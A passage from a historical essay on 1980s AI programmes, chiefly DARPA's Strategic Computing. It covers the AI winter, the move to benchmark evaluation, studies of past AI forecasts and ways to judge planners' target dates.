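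AI researchers had also scaled back their goals before the 1980s. DARPA's first attempt at an integrated machine was Shakey, a robot that could find its way between rooms and push boxes. When the project ended in 1972, the agency stayed interested in reasoning but not in robots. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) cites the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who thought the field had turned from general problem-solving to expert programs during the 1970s because general intelligence was so hard to achieve. On that view, the expert systems of the 1980s were a result of lowered ambitions.

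Researchers outside DARPA tended to blame AI's methods. The robot builder Rodney Brooks complained in 1991 of "a retreat into specialized subproblems". He thought traditional AI had stalled, and he wanted robots that responded directly to their surroundings instead of planning every action in an internal model.

*Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, traces the same change through conferences. Two general meetings dominated AI in the 1980s. Their combined attendance peaked in 1986 and fell until about 1999. By the time numbers recovered in the early 2010s, researchers were spread over about a dozen meetings on subjects such as robots and computer vision. The decline started around the time the expert-system market collapsed and before either of DARPA's large applications had failed, so the market collapse probably contributed more to it than those failures did.

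Some people still thought of AI as one subject. In the standard textbook, first published in 1995, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig organised the whole field around "intelligent agents", programs that perceive their surroundings and act on them.

### A word to avoid

In its account of the AI winter, *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) quotes the speech researcher John Makhoul, who recalled that "AI" became "a dirty word" because of overhyping. DARPA funded research in his field, but he blamed hype in general, and the expert-system companies had produced plenty of it.

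Companies kept some of the technology and changed the name. A program that applied rules to decide whether a customer qualified for a loan would have been called an expert system in 1985, but ten years later its owners might have called the same rules "business logic".

Other researchers avoided the AI label for different reasons. Specialists in symbolic AI ran the main American AI association, so neural network researchers felt more at home elsewhere. They had their own conference from 1987, which eventually outgrew the association's. When Michael Wooldridge chaired the main European AI conference in 2011, he invited machine-learning specialists to join its programme committee, but few were interested. Their lack of interest could be a lasting effect of the AI winter, but it could equally be a result of the two communities working apart for 25 years.

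Some groups had never called their work AI. IBM's speech researchers did not think of theirs as AI in the 1970s, although DARPA classed its own speech programme that way. In Britain, researchers had adopted the name IKBS because of Lighthill's review, before the Alvey programme existed. The term "AI" had already lost respectability before the national programmes, though they may well have made it less respectable still.

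### From promises to scores

DARPA ran its shared speech tests as a benchmark. It gave every laboratory the same examples for developing a system, kept other examples back for the test, and published the scores.

Koch and Peterson argue that DARPA turned to benchmarks because the AI winter had discredited its older way of funding research. They interviewed 45 people, including officials who had introduced the benchmarks. Published error rates were a clear improvement on how DARPA's managers had judged research before. According to Roland and Shiman, whom Koch and Peterson cite, grantees had a "code of silence" about each other's weaknesses, so a manager at a meeting watched for nervousness and sweat.

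Koch and Peterson's explanation doesn't fit the dates very well. They begin the benchmarking era in 1987, but DARPA's Charles Wayne had restarted funding for speech and language in the mid-1980s with an emphasis on evaluation. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, traces this emphasis to the 1960s, when John Pierce of Bell Labs attacked research on machine translation and speech recognition as glamour and deceit, and funding dried up. Wayne needed a programme that could withstand the same accusation.

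Church and Hestness's *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (2019) says that nobody could have obtained money for any other kind of speech and language programme in America at the time. It also mentions the boom and bust in AI, but the land vehicle was still passing its demonstrations in the mid-1980s, so Strategic Computing's failures cannot have been Wayne's original reason for using objective evaluation. Those failures may have helped the method spread, because by 1991 DARPA could compare its speech results with its results in vision. That year, Wayne's *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* still listed objective evaluation as a main feature of the work.

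Koch and Peterson's description of DARPA's earlier funding as generous and nearly free of conditions fits the 1960s well but not Strategic Computing, which had military applications, milestones and dates. Its 1983 plan often lacked a performance measure, however, such as an error rate for speech recognition. The later tests supplied one and didn't require a target year. Laboratories no longer had to promise how good their systems would be in 1992, because the test results showed how good they already were and how fast they were improving.

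Benchmarks have a drawback, which is the main subject of Koch and Peterson's paper. Researchers who compete on accuracy have less reason to work on systems that are cheap to run or can explain their answers, or on new ideas that would score badly at first. Accuracy is also easier to define for some tasks than for others. The percentage of wrong words is close to what users of a dictation program care about, but it is hard to think of a similar number for advice to a fighter pilot, so shared tests might not have made the Pilot's Associate succeed.

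### What forecasters counted

Much later, researchers began to study past AI forecasts systematically. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used 257 predictions that the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, had gathered from literature published since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, a machine with mental abilities comparable to a person's. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, recording a forecast of between 2020 and 2040, for example, as 2030.

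Thirty-four of the 95 predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. In 15 cases the date had already passed, and these failed predictions had much the same pattern as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that people should be far less certain about any date for AI.

Their test excluded nearly everything that the national programmes had promised, because neither a translator that is right 90 per cent of the time nor a vehicle that drives 50 km across country has human-level intelligence. The paper is therefore not a study of how the 1980s programmes performed, even though most of its 15 failed predictions date from before the AI winter. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) later examined five well-known cases in detail, and again none was a national programme.

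The best-known finding of the 2012 paper, that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that a spreadsheet column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, and that Armstrong and Sotala had misread it as recording whether the person was an expert. Ray Kurzweil and several others were in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

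Armstrong sorted the same data by profession and found that 27 per cent of predictions by AI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 54 per cent of predictions by researchers working specifically on general intelligence. Each group had few predictions, but this difference would be expected if people who choose to work on a goal tend to think it is close.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a version with 65 entries, left after its editors removed duplicates and some predictions that were not really about general AI. They also found that surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people, perhaps because people who volunteer predictions often have something exciting to announce.

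### Was the 1980s boom about human-level AI?

Muehlhauser wanted to know whether AI's history of hype was a reason to distrust current forecasts. He read several histories of the field, looked up many of the original predictions and examined the collection of 65. He found only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three were estimates of when computers would match the power of the brain, and had little to do with expert systems.

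He concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about useful programs for narrow tasks. If he is right, people are mostly wrong to cite the 1980s as a second failed prediction of human-level AI.

The DARPA plan supports Muehlhauser's view, since almost all of its objectives concern particular tasks. The Japanese committee's report fits his view less well, because the committee expected robots with near-human intelligence in the 1990s. His count of three excludes this prediction because it covers only predictions by individuals. He was also cautious about the collection, roughly 70 per cent of which came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. It includes almost nothing from the engineers and officials of the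 1980s, so it is a poor guide to what they expected.

His conclusion also leaves the programmes' actual record untouched. Planners can be modest about human-level AI and still be decades wrong about machine translation.

### Targets, plans and forecasts

Adding the national programmes to the forecasting record requires deciding whether their target dates were predictions. Armstrong and Sotala treat a plan as a conditional prediction that it will reach its goal if carried out. A funding target need not be a prediction, because a sponsor may choose it to give researchers a direction.

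| Statement | Example | How to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The Japanese committee's translator for 1990 | By what the research produced and what it cost |
| Conditional plan | DARPA's vision objectives for 1990 and 1992 | By the result, if the plan's conditions held |
| Personal forecast | An expert's estimate that human-level AI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving by a given year | By comparing many such probabilities with what happened |

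Forecasters often score probabilities with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is zero. Suppose that in 1983 a researcher gave each of ten capabilities a 30 per cent chance of arriving by 1992, and three arrived. Her average score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. A colleague who was certain that all ten would arrive scores 0.7. The researcher's forecasts were very good, although seven of the ten capabilities did not arrive by 1992.

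If DARPA had adopted the same ten capabilities as targets, reaching three could have been an excellent result, provided those three were worth more than the cost of all ten. Giving the agency the colleague's score of 0.7 would penalize it for ambition. But if its officials had privately expected three successes and led Congress to expect ten, they would have misled Congress, however valuable the three were.

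A conditional plan should also state the probability that its condition will be met. If a plan has a 50 per cent chance of full funding, and a 60 per cent chance of success with that funding and none without it, its overall chance is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 per cent. If the money never arrives, the plan's failure is not evidence about whether the 60 per cent was right. DARPA cancelled the land vehicle in 1988, so nobody learned whether it would have met its 1990 milestone. Because a planner can nearly always find some unmet condition to explain a failure, DARPA's plan would have been easier to judge if it had stated how small a budget would invalidate its dates.

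According to the Good Science Project, even Cooper, who had insisted on dates, understood that the research was uncertain. For him and Kahn, then, the dates were closer to targets than to sincere forecasts. But the researchers had supplied them as estimates, and the plan described the goals to Congress as achievable. It seems fairest to judge the dates as a conditional plan, on which the speech researchers did well and the vision researchers did badly.

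Armstrong and Sotala also separate "grind", which takes work and money, from "insight", which takes a new idea. They think people predict grind fairly well if they are not personally involved in the project, but DARPA had asked the people who would do the work. They think people can hardly predict insight at all. DARPA's plan assigned a fiscal year both to making chips denser, which was mostly grind, and to recognising a landmark in a forest, which needed ideas that nobody had yet had.

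A forecast with a range avoids some of this false precision. In a 2016 survey, experts estimated the years by which various AI milestones would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible. Levermore (2023) could therefore compare each forecast with events, and judged that AI had advanced faster than the experts expected in writing text and code, but more slowly in robotics and game playing. DARPA's single dates do not show which objectives its planners were nearly sure of and which they merely hoped to meet.

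### A warning about dates

Salisbury uses Strategic Computing to warn the Defense Department against promising too much for large AI projects. She points out that critics had objected at the start. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1984, Severo Ornstein and his co-authors attributed the plan partly to "ordinary naivete" and "unwarranted optimism". They wrote before anyone knew how the programme would end, so their objection was not hindsight.

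Forecasters cannot tell from the warning how far to move a date. Under the tests in the previous chapter's table, the 1,000-word speech system took the five years that DARPA had planned. Dictation took 14 years, desert driving 22 and translation about 37, instead of the nine planned for each. A sceptic who doubled every planned duration in 1983 would have been too pessimistic about the speech system and far too optimistic about translation.

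The warning also depends on why some of the work succeeded. Salisbury credits the progress in speech and language partly to parallel computers and advice from linguists. For speech, this is hard to reconcile with the record: Sphinx ran without a special parallel machine, and Fred Jelinek, who led IBM's speech group, joked that his system improved every time he fired a linguist. A sponsor following Salisbury's explanation might pay for more experts and bigger machines, even though recordings and regular tests had mattered more.

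### The right goals, too early

Brachman, Gunning and Burke draw a more hopeful lesson. They see the land vehicle and the Pilot's Associate as early attempts at the right problem, which DARPA took up again in the 2000s with its vehicle races and the programme that led to Siri. People also link the early vehicle work to later self-driving cars. Carnegie Mellon, where DARPA had paid for road-following research since 1984, won the agency's 2007 race through city traffic. Chris Urmson, who directed that team, then joined the Google project that became Waymo.

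Almost no goal could disprove this reading, because planners whose goal is still unmet may just have been early. The reading also tends to leave out goals that people abandoned and never returned to, such as DARPA's general-purpose expert-system tool with 30,000 rules and ICOT's hope that logic programming would become the basis of ordinary computing. Even for the goals that survived, an early start is only an advantage if the early work helped. The Stanford team that won the 2005 race could buy its hardware, and a programme that began in 1995 might have reached the same point for less money.

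Applying either lesson to a new project requires knowing how much of the technology already exists. Strategic Computing's planners assumed that methods that worked in one narrow setting would work in others, but Amarel found that they did not. *Between the Booms* notes that neural networks have since proved much easier to move between tasks. The same general approach now works for speech, translation and images. The 1980s are therefore a much closer comparison for a project whose schedule includes an ability nobody has yet demonstrated outside the laboratory than for one that mainly has to scale up a method already known to transfer.
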